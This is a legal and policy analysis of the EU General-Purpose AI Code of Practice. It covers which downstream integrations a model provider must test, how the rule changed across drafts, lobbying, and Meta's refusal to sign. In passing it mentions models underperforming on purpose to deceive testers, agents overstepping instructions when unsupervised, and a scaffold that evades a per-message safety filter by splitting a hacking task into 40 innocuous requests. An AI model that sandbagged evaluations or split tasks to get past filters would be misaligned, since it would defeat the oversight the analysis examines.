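Both the scenarios and the model evaluations under Measure 3.2 inform the estimate of probability and severity. The evaluations must assess the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The Signatory could give the agent the same tasks offline, online with approval for each page, and online with no approval. This would show whether the agent completes more harmful tasks when it is online, and whether it oversteps its instructions more often when nobody has to approve its actions. The "and/or" leaves some doubt about whether a Signatory must run a comparison like this, although Appendix 3.2 requires the test setup to match the model's expected use.

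The Code also requires lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points that the Signatory chooses and justifies. Measure 1.2 suggests several ways to define them, including training compute, user access and affordances. The planned change will prompt a new test if the Signatory has made unsupervised internet access a trigger point, but not if all its trigger points depend on training compute, because the company has not trained the model further.

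In the Model Report, the Signatory explains to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires an update if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as access to additional tools, has "materially undermined" that explanation. If the update results from a deliberate change to the model, the Signatory must complete a full new assessment before it releases the change. The Code's glossary treats versions with different tools or safety mitigations as versions of the same model, so removing the approval step probably counts as a change to the model.

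If a customer instead removes the approval step in its own product, the Signatory has to update its report only within a "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of grounds for doing so. The customer's agents could run unsupervised for months before that.

### Risk tiers and the gap they leave

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, Signatories divide it into tiers. Measure 4.1 requires them to define these tiers "in terms of model capabilities", while propensities, risk estimates and other metrics are optional. Unsupervised internet access could therefore make a model riskier without moving it into a higher tier.

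There are good reasons to base tiers on capabilities. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies must set measurable tiers in advance, which makes it harder to relax the criteria when a release is due. A provider can measure capabilities before release but can only forecast how many users a model will have. If tiers depended on tools and users, a model might change tier whenever a large customer altered its product.

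For tools, the gap is smaller than it looks. Suppose a Signatory defines its cyber tiers by the hardest simulated attack the model can complete. If it tested the model with a good scaffold and a full set of tools, the result approximates the model's absolute capabilities, and connecting the model to the internet later should not change its tier. If it tested with too few tools, a better test might put the model in a higher tier, but the Code already requires Signatories to guard against such under-elicitation.

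Oversight and reach are harder to deal with. A model that gains 10 million users or loses its human reviewers does no better in a simulated attack, so its capability score stays the same. In the example at the start of this section, incidents rose from five to 1,000 with no change in capability.

Several other provisions address this. When deciding whether the risk is acceptable, the Signatory must consider everything it learned in identifying and analysing the risk, not only the tier. It must also justify how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable, which would be difficult if they ignored an obvious change in oversight. And it must apply a safety margin that allows for changes in the sources of risk. The Code gives the example of improved capabilities, but Appendix 1.3 also lists affordances as sources, so the margin should cover changes in them too. Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report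 must describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A Signatory could write, for instance, that its conclusion depends on human approval of certain actions.

A Signatory can avoid some of the Code's requirements if a new model counts as "similarly safe" to an earlier one, but benchmark scores alone aren't enough to establish this. Appendix 2.2 also requires that the Signatory know of no difference in affordances that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

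Read together, these provisions require a Signatory to take a new affordance into account even if the tier stays the same, but they are less definite than the tiers. The Code sets no size for the safety margin, and the Signatory makes the first judgement about whether a change is material. The Signatory's framework must also describe which protections it would need at each tier, but there is no equivalent list for affordances. If a model's human reviewers are removed, for example, the framework may not specify which protections to add.

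## Which downstream setups must a provider test under the Code?

Under the Code, a Signatory must test its model in conditions that match how it expects people to use the model. In forming that expectation, it must consider AI systems that somebody plans to build on the model and those it knows companies have already built on similar models. These are fewer than all the systems it could foresee. The Code uses reasonable foreseeability as the standard for risk assessment in general, of which testing is only one part.

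### Assessment is wider than testing

The broad standard is in recital (b) of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Signatories acknowledge there that the chapter concerns providers of models, not providers of AI systems, but that their assessment "should include, as reasonably foreseeable, the system architecture", other software that may surround the model, and the computing resources available when it runs.

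According to the recital, these matter because they influence the model's effects, for example by making safeguards more or less effective. Suppose a filter checks one message at a time for signs of hacking. It may catch a chat user who asks for help breaking into a network. A scaffold could divide the same job into 40 small requests, most of which look like routine maintenance, and the filter might pass nearly all of them. A Signatory that tested the filter only in a chat window would overestimate its effectiveness.

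A recital guides how people read the rules that follow, but it does not normally create duties. The duties are in the Code's Commitments, Measures and appendices. The glossary also defines "assessment" broadly as identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. A Signatory can therefore account for a foreseeable use by including it in a risk scenario, or in its estimate of how likely harm is, without building and testing a system for that use.

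### The two minimums in Appendix 3.2

Appendix 3.2 requires Signatories to test models with state-of-the-art elicitation, to avoid under-elicitation and to make it harder for the model to deceive its testers, for instance by doing badly on purpose. The Code suggests adjusting the computing time, rate limits, scaffold and tools, fine-tuning the model, and improving the prompts. Whatever methods a Signatory chooses, its testing must meet two minimums.

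When testing for misuse, the Signatory must match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" in its own risk scenarios. If a scenario involves a criminal group that can write a good scaffold and pay for long runs, the testers need a scaffold and a budget at least as good. Measure 2.2 requires appropriate scenarios, and the Code describes cyber offence in terms of "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", so a Signatory would struggle to justify lightening its work by considering only unskilled criminals.

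The Code's rules on protecting models from theft require a Signatory to plan for outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend on one operation. That description does not bind the testers, but it would be odd for a Signatory to guard its model against such a group and then ignore it when testing the model.

The other minimum concerns expected use. The Signatory must match the model's "expected use context", for example with equivalent scaffolding or access to tools. An integration helps to determine that context if it is:

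- planned or considered for the model; or
- currently in use with a similar model, provided that the Signatory knows of it and cannot exclude a similar use of its own model.

The Code joins the two conditions with "and/or". The more natural reading is that an integration counts if it satisfies either one, so a Signatory probably cannot choose which to apply.

The glossary defines "use" as use by the Signatory "or other actors", so a Signatory cannot limit the expected context to its own products. The phrase "planned or considered" does not specify whose plans count. Those of the Signatory's product team do, and so, on the ordinary meaning, do those of a customer that tells the Signatory what it intends to build. "Considered" also covers ideas that nobody has approved. An idea that managers discussed and dropped is hardly part of the model's expected use, though a literal reading of "considered"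 would include it.

The glossary of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines a "similar model" as one that the Signatory assumes to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances, based on the information available to it. It can be a rival's model or the Signatory's own earlier one. The definition works badly for a model far more capable than anything on the market. If no existing model is similar, no existing product counts under the second condition, so the duty covers less even though the risk is greater.

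That result is hard to reconcile with recital (i), which requires Signatories to interpret the Code in light of its objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. It also doesn't fit how customers behave, since many switch their existing product to a better model when one comes out. The glossary partly solves this because it treats "safe reference models" as similar. These are existing models that a Signatory can use as a standard of comparison for safety. If an earlier model has that status, its integrations would probably be part of the expected context of a more capable successor.

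The Signatory must "match" the expected context, and it uses the integrations only to inform its view of that context. Appendix 3.2 does not require a separate test for each integration or an exact copy of any of them. If ten customers have given a model much the same tools and permissions, one good setup could cover all ten.

### Four integrations

Suppose a Signatory is about to release a model that is good at programming, and its staff are deciding which setups to use in the cyber-offence tests. They might consider four integrations:

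| Integration | Planned or considered for this model? | In use with a similar model? | Known to the Signatory? | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Signatory's own coding agent | Yes | Yes, with its previous model | Yes | Required |
| A security product that another company has publicly built on a rival's model | Not as far as the Signatory knows | Yes, if the rival's model is similar | Almost certainly | Arguable, but usually required |
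| A bank's private workflow | Perhaps, by the bank | Yes, with the Signatory's previous model | No | Not required |
| A kind of tool that does not yet exist | No | No | No | Not required |

The coding agent is the easy case because the Signatory designed the product, plans to put the new model in it and can run the tests there. The Signatory need not use the product in every evaluation, because the Code organises evaluations by risk. For example, a test of hacking ability may depend on the agent's access to a terminal, which would add little to a test of whether the model can manipulate voters.

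A Signatory can test an imitation of the product if the two are equivalent, but it should check that they are. On CORE-Bench, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 did far worse in the researchers' scaffold than in Claude Code. A provider that had tested the model in that scaffold instead of Claude Code would have given it similar work without matching the context in which customers use it.

Suppose the security product scans a client's network for weaknesses and then tries to exploit them. A Signatory that wants to leave the product out of its testing could dispute whether the rival's model is similar to its own. That is difficult to argue if the Signatory compares the two models in its own marketing.

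A better argument is that the Signatory has excluded this use. The Code does not define "exclude". The Signatory's terms of service might forbid customers to attack networks, but the Code lists breaches of use restrictions among the things a Signatory could monitor, so its drafters evidently expected some customers to ignore them. Selling only to vetted customers and blocking suspicious requests would be more convincing. But if the Signatory's conclusion then depends on the block, Appendix 3.3 requires it to test whether the block works, including against people trying to get round it. The Signatory could therefore end up building something close to the security product anyway. A Signatory that publishes its model's parameters can't exclude any use in practice.

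The Code's minimum for misuse testing might also require a similar test. If the criminals in the Signatory's scenario could build such a product themselves, the testers have to match what those criminals could build, whether or not the commercial version counts as expected use.

Suppose the bank has connected the Signatory's previous model to its loan files and payment software and plans to switch to the new one, but the Signatory has never heard of this plan. The Signatory can't be required to take the integration into account, because a plan it doesn't know about cannot inform what it expects. Read literally, the first condition would cover the integration anyway, since the bank has "planned" it for the model and the condition has no knowledge requirement.

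The Signatory may still know that other banks use models to read customer files and draft letters. It may then have to test a setup of that type, which would cover much of what this bank does. But the test would miss whatever is unusual about this bank's setup, such as permission to send payments without a second approval, and that may be the most dangerous part.

If the bank uses the Signatory's own service, the Signatory's logs may contain the list of tools that the bank's scaffold sends to the model. The Code also does not settle whether the Signatory "knows" about the workflow if no employee has read that list. If the bank uses the model through Amazon's Bedrock with no data retention, the Signatory probably has no such logs.

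A provider cannot be expected to test a model with a tool that nobody has invented. That changes if the Signatory's engineers are designing the tool, because it is then "considered for the model". It may also change if the tool is new but simple, because testers who must match a skilled attacker should ask what that attacker could write in a few weeks. That could include software that does not exist on the day of the test.

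Future tools still belong in the wider assessment. Under Recital (g), Signatories are to extrapolate from current adoption and research trends when they identify risks, and Measure 3.1 lists forecasting as one way to gather information. If the tool appears later and materially changes how companies integrate the model, the provider has a reason to update the Model Report, because Measure 7.6 lists such a change as an example.

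### Is ignorance a defence?

The second condition covers integrations "known to the Signatory", which probably means those it actually knows about, not those it should have known about. The drafters used more objective wording elsewhere, such as "reasonably foreseeable" in recital (b) and Measure 7.2. Measure 10.1 also supports this reading. It requires a Signatory to keep a detailed description of how its model fits into AI systems, including how the software components feed into one another, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information".

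On that reading, a Signatory could reduce its testing by learning as little as possible about the market. Measure 3.1 makes this harder by requiring the Signatory to gather information that is not tied to its own model, through methods such as web searches, market analyses and expert interviews, in as much breadth and depth as the risk calls for. Measure 3.2 then requires the Signatory to use that information in designing its tests. A web search would probably turn up the security product. A Signatory that never searched might truthfully say that it did not know of the product, but it would struggle to show that it had complied with Measure 3.1.

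This argument has a weakness, because the methods in Measure 3.1 are only examples, and the Code illustrates market analysis with the capabilities of other models, not with the products that companies build on them. A Signatory could claim to have done its market analysis after studying its rivals' benchmark scores and learning nothing about security products. The dispute would then be about whether its search was "appropriate for the systemic risk". For cyber offence, it is hard to see how a search could meet that standard if it ignored the hacking tools people build with models.

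Measure 7.3 requires a Signatory to explain in its Model Report its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and integrate it into AI systems. For instance, a Signatory could state that it has little information about how banks use its models and has assumed that a person approves each payment. If that assumption turns out to be wrong, the AI Office can see which of the report's conclusions depended on it.

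The AI Office can also compare a Signatory's tests with the model's expected uses and known integrations. Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe the model's expected use, and Measure 7.3 requires it to describe how the testers elicited the model. On request, the Signatory must provide its description of known integrations under Measure 10.1. If that description includes agents with access to payments and none of the tests involved payment software, the Signatory would have to explain why.

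In a large company, the sales team may know what a customer is building while the people who design the tests do not. Appendix 3.2 refers to what "the Signatory" knows, which suggests that the knowledge of the whole company counts. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) points out that Measure 8.2 requires providers to give those responsible for managing risk access to information and knowledge. A Signatory that kept its sales team's knowledge from its testers might therefore have broken that Measure as well.

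The same report interprets the Code as EU lawyers interpret legislation. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text, the purpose, and the principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a provision so that it achieves its aim). The report applies these methods to Commitment 8, but they are also useful for Appendix 3.2. The ordinary meaning favours a Signatory that did not know. Purpose and *effet utile* count against one that avoided finding out, since the rule would achieve little if companies could escape it by not looking. Proportionality counts against requiring a provider to investigate every customer.

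A provider can therefore reasonably plead ignorance of the bank's workflow, but that defence is weak for the security product. Signatories recognise in recital (e) that cooperation with downstream providers is important and may involve agreements to share information, but the chapter does not firmly require them to survey customers. This gives them an incentive not to ask what customers are building, because a Signatory that asks and gets useful answers may have to run more tests than a competitor that never asks.

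### When the minimums apply

Appendix 3 applies only to the evaluations in a full risk assessment. A Signatory must complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market and whenever Measure 7.6 requires it to update the Model Report. For its most capable models, Measure 7.6 requires an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed.

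The lighter evaluations between full assessments need not follow Appendix 3. A sample framework that METR (2025) derived from the Code separates them from full assessments and calls for defined trigger points for each. Suppose a Signatory releases a model in January, and in March a customer launches the first product that lets the model control industrial machinery. The Signatory's next routine check might be an automated set of questions that gives the model no tools, which would reveal nothing about its control of machinery. The Signatory must account for the expected use context again only at the next full assessment, which a material change in the model's integrations can trigger.

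Even in a full assessment, the Signatory need not repeat earlier work that is still appropriate, and recital (c) makes the degree of scrutiny proportionate to the risk. The Commission's Joint Research Centre similarly recommends tiered evaluation, with only some models undergoing the more rigorous and costly safety tests. Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, including the time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. In a month, a team can build and check a few realistic setups, but not hundreds.

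The relief in Appendix 2 for "similarly safe or safer" models requires a safe reference model. The reference model must either have had a full assessment that found its risks acceptable or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The Signatory must also have enough information about it and no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially add to the risk. An old reference model is therefore of little use to a developer whose new model is much more capable.

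The relief for similarly safe models is also limited. A Signatory with such a model does not need independent external evaluators, a published summary of its Model Report or the six-monthly updates, but none of these exemptions mentions Appendix 3.2. The appendix refers in general terms to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, so a Signatory might argue for lighter elicitation as well, but the text offers little support for this.

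A model can lose this status because of new integrations. Appendix 2.2 requires that the Signatory not reasonably foresee a materially different risk scenario for the new model. If the coding agent asked for approval before each command with the old model and will run unattended with the new one, the scenarios for cyber offence and loss of control may well differ. Because the standard is what the Signatory can reasonably foresee, it could lose the exemption over an integration it did not know about but should have expected.

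### Official and academic readings

As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have published guidance on what "planned or considered", "known" or "cannot exclude" mean in Appendix 3.2. Its work on the chapter has focused on other questions. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office and the Signatories discuss how to apply the Code, covered risk forecasting and harmful manipulation scenarios at its third meeting. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office said at the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, that information about real-world use can complement tests before release. That statement supports learning from actual integrations but does not settle which ones a Signatory must test beforehand.

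The AI Office has also been working on who should do the testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July workshop on how to score outside evaluators' qualifications and independence. Another workshop, planned for January 2027, will cover "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a provider for an extended period with access much like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* does not list the choice of integrations as a topic. Embedded evaluators could still make the first condition of the expected-use minimum easier to enforce, because their access to internal systems, staff and documents might let them see which products the provider is considering.

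Academic writing has not gone much further. *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal study published in March 2026, says the Code does not treat identifying systemic risk as "a purely abstract exercise" and describes an assessment that combines evaluations, scenarios, estimates of harm and monitoring. This fits recital (b) but does not settle which integrations the tests should include. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) says evaluations should fit the model's expected use context but does not explain how a provider should determine that context.

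Short summaries of the rule tend to overstate its scope. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares the Code with the practice of eight companies, correctly gives both minimums but omits the conditions about knowledge and exclusion. CSET describes the chapter as the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test their models against "a range of foreseeable harms". That fairly describes the chapter's aim, though foreseeable harms differ from known integrations.

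*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code for giving too little practical guidance on turning its requirements into a working system of risk management. It concerns companies' safety frameworks, but the criticism applies equally well to Appendix 3.2. Lawyers often resolve ambiguities in EU legislation by comparing translations, but they cannot do this with the Code because, as the Future of Life Institute notes, it is officially available only in English.

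GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* is the closest template for a detailed reading of Appendix 3.2, although it concerns Measure 7.1. It considers which system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins) a Signatory must give the AI Office when the same model runs with many different ones, and it uses the measure's purpose to find an answer. Appendix 3.2 raises much the same problem with integrations instead of prompts. GovAI also expects the Code to serve as a benchmark for companies that have not signed it, so the meaning of "expected use context" could matter to Meta as well.

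## What was disputed while the Code was drafted?

The March 2025 draft of the Code had a wider testing rule than the final text, which came out four months later. The draft required model evaluations to take into account "reasonably foreseeable integrations" of a model into an AI system. Appendix 3.2 of the final text refers instead to planned or considered integrations, or those the Signatory knows about.

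Independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote all the drafts, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake chaired the three groups on systemic risk. The December and March drafts include short notes in which the chairs explain what they changed. The final chapter has no such notes, so explanations of the last change to the rule on integrations are partly guesswork.

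### Where each draft deals with integrations

The first draft dates from 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). It was light on detail and asked stakeholders open questions. Measure 7 covered safety frameworks, Measure 12 covered safety and security mitigations, and Measure 13 covered reports to the AI Office.

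The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed in December 2024. Its Section III covers models with systemic risk, and Commitment 10 in that section contains most of the rules on testing. The chairs explained that most changes to this Commitment since November clarified it, in response to requests to define key terms such as "scientific rigour".

The European Commission published the March 2025 draft as four files. The first lists the Commitments and states only in general terms that Signatories will consider a model's affordances and context. The rule on integrations is Measure II.4.7, in the fourth file, on safety and security. The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, no longer has a separate Measure on integrations.

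| Subject | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 | March to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrations that tests must reflect | The Signatory's own planned systems; some customers test theirs | "reasonably foreseeable integrations" | Those planned or considered, or known and in use with similar models | Narrower |
| How closely | "consider this future deployment situation" | "take into account" | "match the expected use context" | Stricter |
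| Abilities to bring out | "capabilities, propensities and effects" | "upper limit of current and reasonably foreseeable capabilities" | "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" | Narrower on future abilities |
| Misuse in risk scenarios | No explicit foreseeability test | "reasonably foreseeable uses and misuses" | "appropriate" scenarios | Less definite |
| Information from customers | Licences require customers to share evidence | "best efforts to cooperate", in some cases | A recital calls cooperation important | Narrower |

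### December: some customers would have done the testing

Suppose a 12-person firm licenses a Signatory's model and builds a tool that lets the model install software updates on hospital computers. Under Measure 10.5 of the December draft, whether the Signatory had to test that tool depended on what else the Signatory sold.

If the Signatory only licensed its model to businesses or released it as open source, it had to enforce licence terms requiring firms that built with the model to test it themselves. Each firm had to test a system representative of its planned product, and its tests had to be as rigorous as the Signatory's own, with some allowance for the firm's resources. The Signatory could supply information and testing software but did not have to.

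If the Signatory also planned its own chatbot, Measure 10.5 required it to test the model with the chatbot in mind but had no specific rule for the hospital tool. A large developer with its own products could therefore have had to do less about its customers' systems than a company that only sold licences. The drafters are unlikely to have intended this. They acknowledged in a recital of the same draft that some risks are best assessed by considering how a model "could be integrated", regardless of who integrates it.

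The December draft demanded more effort. For the most severe risks, it required a Signatory to put roughly as much work into elicitation as into its leading research projects outside safety. A suggested indicator set the target at 75% of the engineering hours spent on the largest such project.

### March: the duty moved to the model provider

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reversed the position on the hospital tool. The firm no longer had to test anything under the Code, but the Signatory had to account for the tool in its own evaluations if the integration was reasonably foreseeable, whether or not the Signatory also sold a chatbot. This type of integration probably was foreseeable, since companies already used models to operate computers.

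This was the widest wording in the three later texts, but in their note on Measure II.4.7 the chairs wrote that the main change was that collecting information through licences was no longer mandatory, which gave Signatories more flexibility. The chairs mentioned neither the new phrase "reasonably foreseeable integrations" nor the end of customers' duty to test in the note. Perhaps they thought the December recital had already implied the wider standard.

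The new duty applied only "as necessary" and "as appropriate to the systemic risk assessed", and it required Signatories to take an integration into account, which is less demanding than testing it. A Signatory might have argued that a general test of computer control covered the hospital tool well enough.

The March draft was more lenient on effort. The chairs removed the target for engineering hours because it did not suit the size and structure of many providers and would not have been sufficient. They said they dropped several other numerical targets because companies could have met them without achieving their purpose.

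### July: fewer integrations, but a closer match

The final rule depends on the phrase "expected use context", which began in a Measure about languages. In December, Measure 10.6 required evaluations to match a model's "expected usage context", and its main example was that a multilingual model should not be tested only in English. In March, the equivalent Measure covered languages, images and robotics, while integrations had their own Measure with the foreseeability standard. The final text combined the two subjects in Appendix 3.2 and kept the standard from the Measure on languages.

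"Expected" is the narrower word. A provider can foresee that some customer might let a model run hospital computers without expecting any customer to do so. If the Signatory in the example has never heard of such a tool, the March draft would still have required it to give such tools some thought in its evaluations, but Appendix 3.2 probably does not.

The final text can be stricter than the March draft for a known integration that the Signatory cannot exclude. It requires the tests to match that use even if the use is unlikely, whereas the March draft would have let the Signatory merely take it into account.

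Foreseeability remains in recital (b), which covers the whole assessment, but it is no longer in the Measure on risk scenarios. Cooperation with customers moved from a Measure to a recital. Under the March draft, a Signatory that had no products of its own and knew too little about its customers' systems had to use its best efforts to obtain the missing information.

Two further changes between March and July affect how often a provider has to look at new products. The March draft allowed a Signatory to reuse an earlier assessment only if it had derived the new model directly from the old one. In their note, the chairs warned that too broad a definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole" and asked for criticism. The final rules on "similarly safe" models do not require the new model to derive from the old one, although they grant different relief. The second change made the rules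 stricter. The December draft required a new assessment at least every six months, the March draft dropped the fixed interval to avoid unnecessary work, and the final text restored it for the most capable models.

### The case for a narrow duty

One objection to the drafts was that they went beyond the Act. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the drafters to keep to the Act's scope and write less prescriptive Measures. Applied to integrations, the objection is that Article 55 binds providers of models, and that the Act has separate rules for the companies that build and sell AI systems. On this view, a code that made model providers test systems would add a duty that Parliament and the member states never agreed to.

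The counterargument is that Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's use. Nobody uses a model without some software around it, so a provider can't assess use while ignoring systems. The chairs accepted part of each argument. Every text since December states that the rules concern models and not systems, but also tells providers to consider the systems.

A second argument is that downstream uses have no limit. If a model has 10,000 business customers and each connects it to five tools of its own, there are 50,000 connections, not counting combinations. A duty without a limit is also hard to enforce fairly, because almost any use can look foreseeable after an accident.

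This argument is strong against a duty to test every integration, but no draft contained such a duty. The March draft required only what was reasonably foreseeable and relevant to the risk, and one setup can represent many similar connections. Still, the final text seems to reflect the worry about boundaries more than any other. A company and a regulator can check records of what the company knew and planned, but deciding what was foreseeable means judging what a careful provider would have thought.

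The downstream provider also knows things that the model provider does not. The 12-person firm knows which hospital computers its tool can reach, who approves an update and what happens if one fails. The Signatory would have to guess, and a test based on a wrong guess could be worse than none if it gave false reassurance. The December draft accepted this argument for Signatories without products of their own. But the firm is unlikely to employ anybody who can judge whether a model is concealing its abilities during a test. The final text draws on the firm's knowledge only where that knowledge reaches the Signatory.

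Finally, a wide duty could make several companies repeat the same work. If the hospital tool falls under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, the firm must already manage the tool's risks and the hospital has duties too, so a test by the model provider would be a third check.

However, the three would look for different things. The firm would examine whether its tool updates computers safely, but it would have no reason to ask whether the same model, in 500 similar tools, could give an attacker a way into hospitals across Europe. Many products also fall outside the high-risk rules. The drafters tried to limit duplication by encouraging providers to share evaluation methods and letting them keep assessments that are still appropriate, but they did not exempt Signatories whose customers had tested their own products.

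### The case for a broad duty

Much of the case for a broad duty rests on where harm occurs, which depends partly on a model's scaffold and on the people who oversee it. If a provider tests only the setups it already knows, its results will be least informative about new kinds of product, with which nobody has any experience.

A provider could reply that it cannot imitate a product nobody has built, and that it would learn more from watching real use than from an invented test. This argument is persuasive for unusual products and for harms that build up slowly, but less so for a cyber-attack that could do its damage before the monitoring data arrived. The final Code uses both tests that imitate products and monitoring of real use, but it narrows the testing.

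Another argument is that customers who buy access to a model usually cannot test it properly. Under Appendix 3.4 of the final chapter, evaluation teams should have, where appropriate, the model's reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards, but these customers normally get neither. They can test whether the model refuses a dangerous request in their own product, but not what it could do if someone bypassed the refusal. The December draft would have let Signatories help customers with information and software, which small firms could have used. But giving thousands of firms a model without safeguards, so that each could test it properly, would create a larger risk than the one they were testing for.

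The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, welcomed the Code's focus on models for a related reason. When the third draft appeared, the institute's director, Gaia Marcus, compared general-purpose models to engines that power countless applications. She argued that regulators set safety standards for car engines rather than certifying every car separately. A defect in the engine affects every car, and the manufacturer can fix it for all of them.

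The engine comparison supports making the model provider responsible, but it is less useful for deciding how many systems the provider must consider. An engine has a fairly well-defined job, and its maker can test it on a bench at speeds and temperatures that cover most vehicles. A model has a much wider range of uses. The provider also can't always fix the problem. If the hospital tool is dangerous because it needs no approval for updates, only the firm or the hospital can add the approval step. The chairs acknowledged in December that a model provider might be able to assess some risks but not reduce them.

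The provider still has a reason to assess systems built with its model, because it can warn customers, restrict access or decline to release the model. It may also be the only company with the resources to do so. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, reviewed the December draft in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. He judged the most intensive requirements "(mostly) feasible for big companies", though he added that this did not mean all was well. His judgement covers the draft as a whole, not Measure 10.5 in particular.

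In a statement published with the final text, the chairs said they had written the chapter on the assumption that it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. They also warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the Act's compute threshold. A duty to study many kinds of integration is easier to justify for that small group of providers than for the providers of hundreds of models.

In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had helped to negotiate the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They objected that the third draft had made it voluntary to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Their letter concerned which risks a provider must assess, a question that overlaps with which integrations it must test. The December draft had listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every Signatory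 must assess. It gave the example of using a model to build applications, because this could carry a discriminatory pattern into many downstream systems.

The members of Parliament wanted discrimination listed as a mandatory risk, but the final chapter does not include it among its four. Non-discrimination appears only in a longer list of examples that Signatories must draw on when they look for other systemic risks. If a Signatory looks and concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind, Appendix 3.2 does not require it to test for discrimination in a recruitment tool or a loan system.

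### What is known about lobbying

An initial consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first and second drafts drew 354 and 336, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records a separate workshop for model providers on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. For the final round of drafting, the European Commission again offered workshops to model providers and to member states' representatives, and said the chairs planned to invite civil society and downstream industry to additional ones.

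Model providers therefore had a channel that most participants lacked, officially because they would have to follow the Code. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, alleged that large technology companies had used structural advantages in the drafting to weaken the Code.

Access is documented, but no record shows whether it affected the rule about integrations. The chairs often cite "stakeholder feedback" for a change without saying whose it was, and their note on Measure II.4.7 doesn't cite any. The rule's wording could also have other explanations. A duty limited to known integrations is easier to defend as a rule about models, and the chairs' closing statement referred to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". The statement did not discuss integrations, so it is unclear whether the chairs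 had this rule in mind.

### Meta's refusal to sign

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the company's decision on LinkedIn eight days after the Code came out. His reasons were that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the scope of the Act.

He did not say which measures he meant or mention the testing of downstream integrations. He mentioned other companies' products only when he warned that the rules would hold back European businesses that wanted to build on advanced models. His complaint about scope could refer to Appendix 3.2, but it could equally refer to the copyright chapter or to external evaluators.

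Meta would have had grounds to object to the rule on integrations, because it had published the parameters of its Llama models, and a company that does so cannot exclude any use it knows about. But the final text required less of such a company in this respect than the March draft, which would have covered foreseeable integrations whether or not Meta knew of them. xAI signed the chapter that contains Appendix 3.2 but rejected the Code's other two chapters.

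## What does "reasonably foreseeable" mean in EU product law?

Neither the AI Act nor the Code defines "reasonably foreseeable" on its own. The closest definition is that of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in Article 3(13) of the Act. In the European Commission's online copy of the Act, this means using an AI system in a way that does not fit its intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Because the definition itself uses "reasonably foreseeable", it gives little guidance on how far ahead a company must look. It does give a starting point, the *intended purpose*, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

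Article 3(13) of the AI Act covers AI systems, which usually have an intended purpose. A company that sells software for finding fractures in adults' X-rays can expect some hospitals to try it on children. A general-purpose model, by definition, has no comparable purpose.

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) uses the phrase differently, referring to "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety and other interests. The provider therefore has to foresee effects whether or not anybody misuses the model. If thousands of companies use a coding agent exactly as its maker intended, and it puts the same security hole into all their software, the effect on public security could be foreseeable even though nobody misused the agent.

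The Act does not specify how likely an effect must be, or what a provider should know about its customers. EU product law has used the term "reasonably foreseeable" for more than 30 years and offers some answers. They apply only by analogy, because each law's definitions apply only to that law.

### Safety duties before sale

The maker of a cordless drill, for example, designs it to drill holes and drive screws, and describes those uses in the instructions. People also mix plaster with it, fit other companies' batteries and use it one-handed on a ladder.

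The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), allows companies to sell consumers only safe products. A product is safe if it presents no risk, or only a minimal and acceptable one, "under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". A drill meant for builders falls under the Regulation if consumers are likely to use it too. According to one of its recitals, professional products that have "migrated to the consumer market" can endanger consumers.

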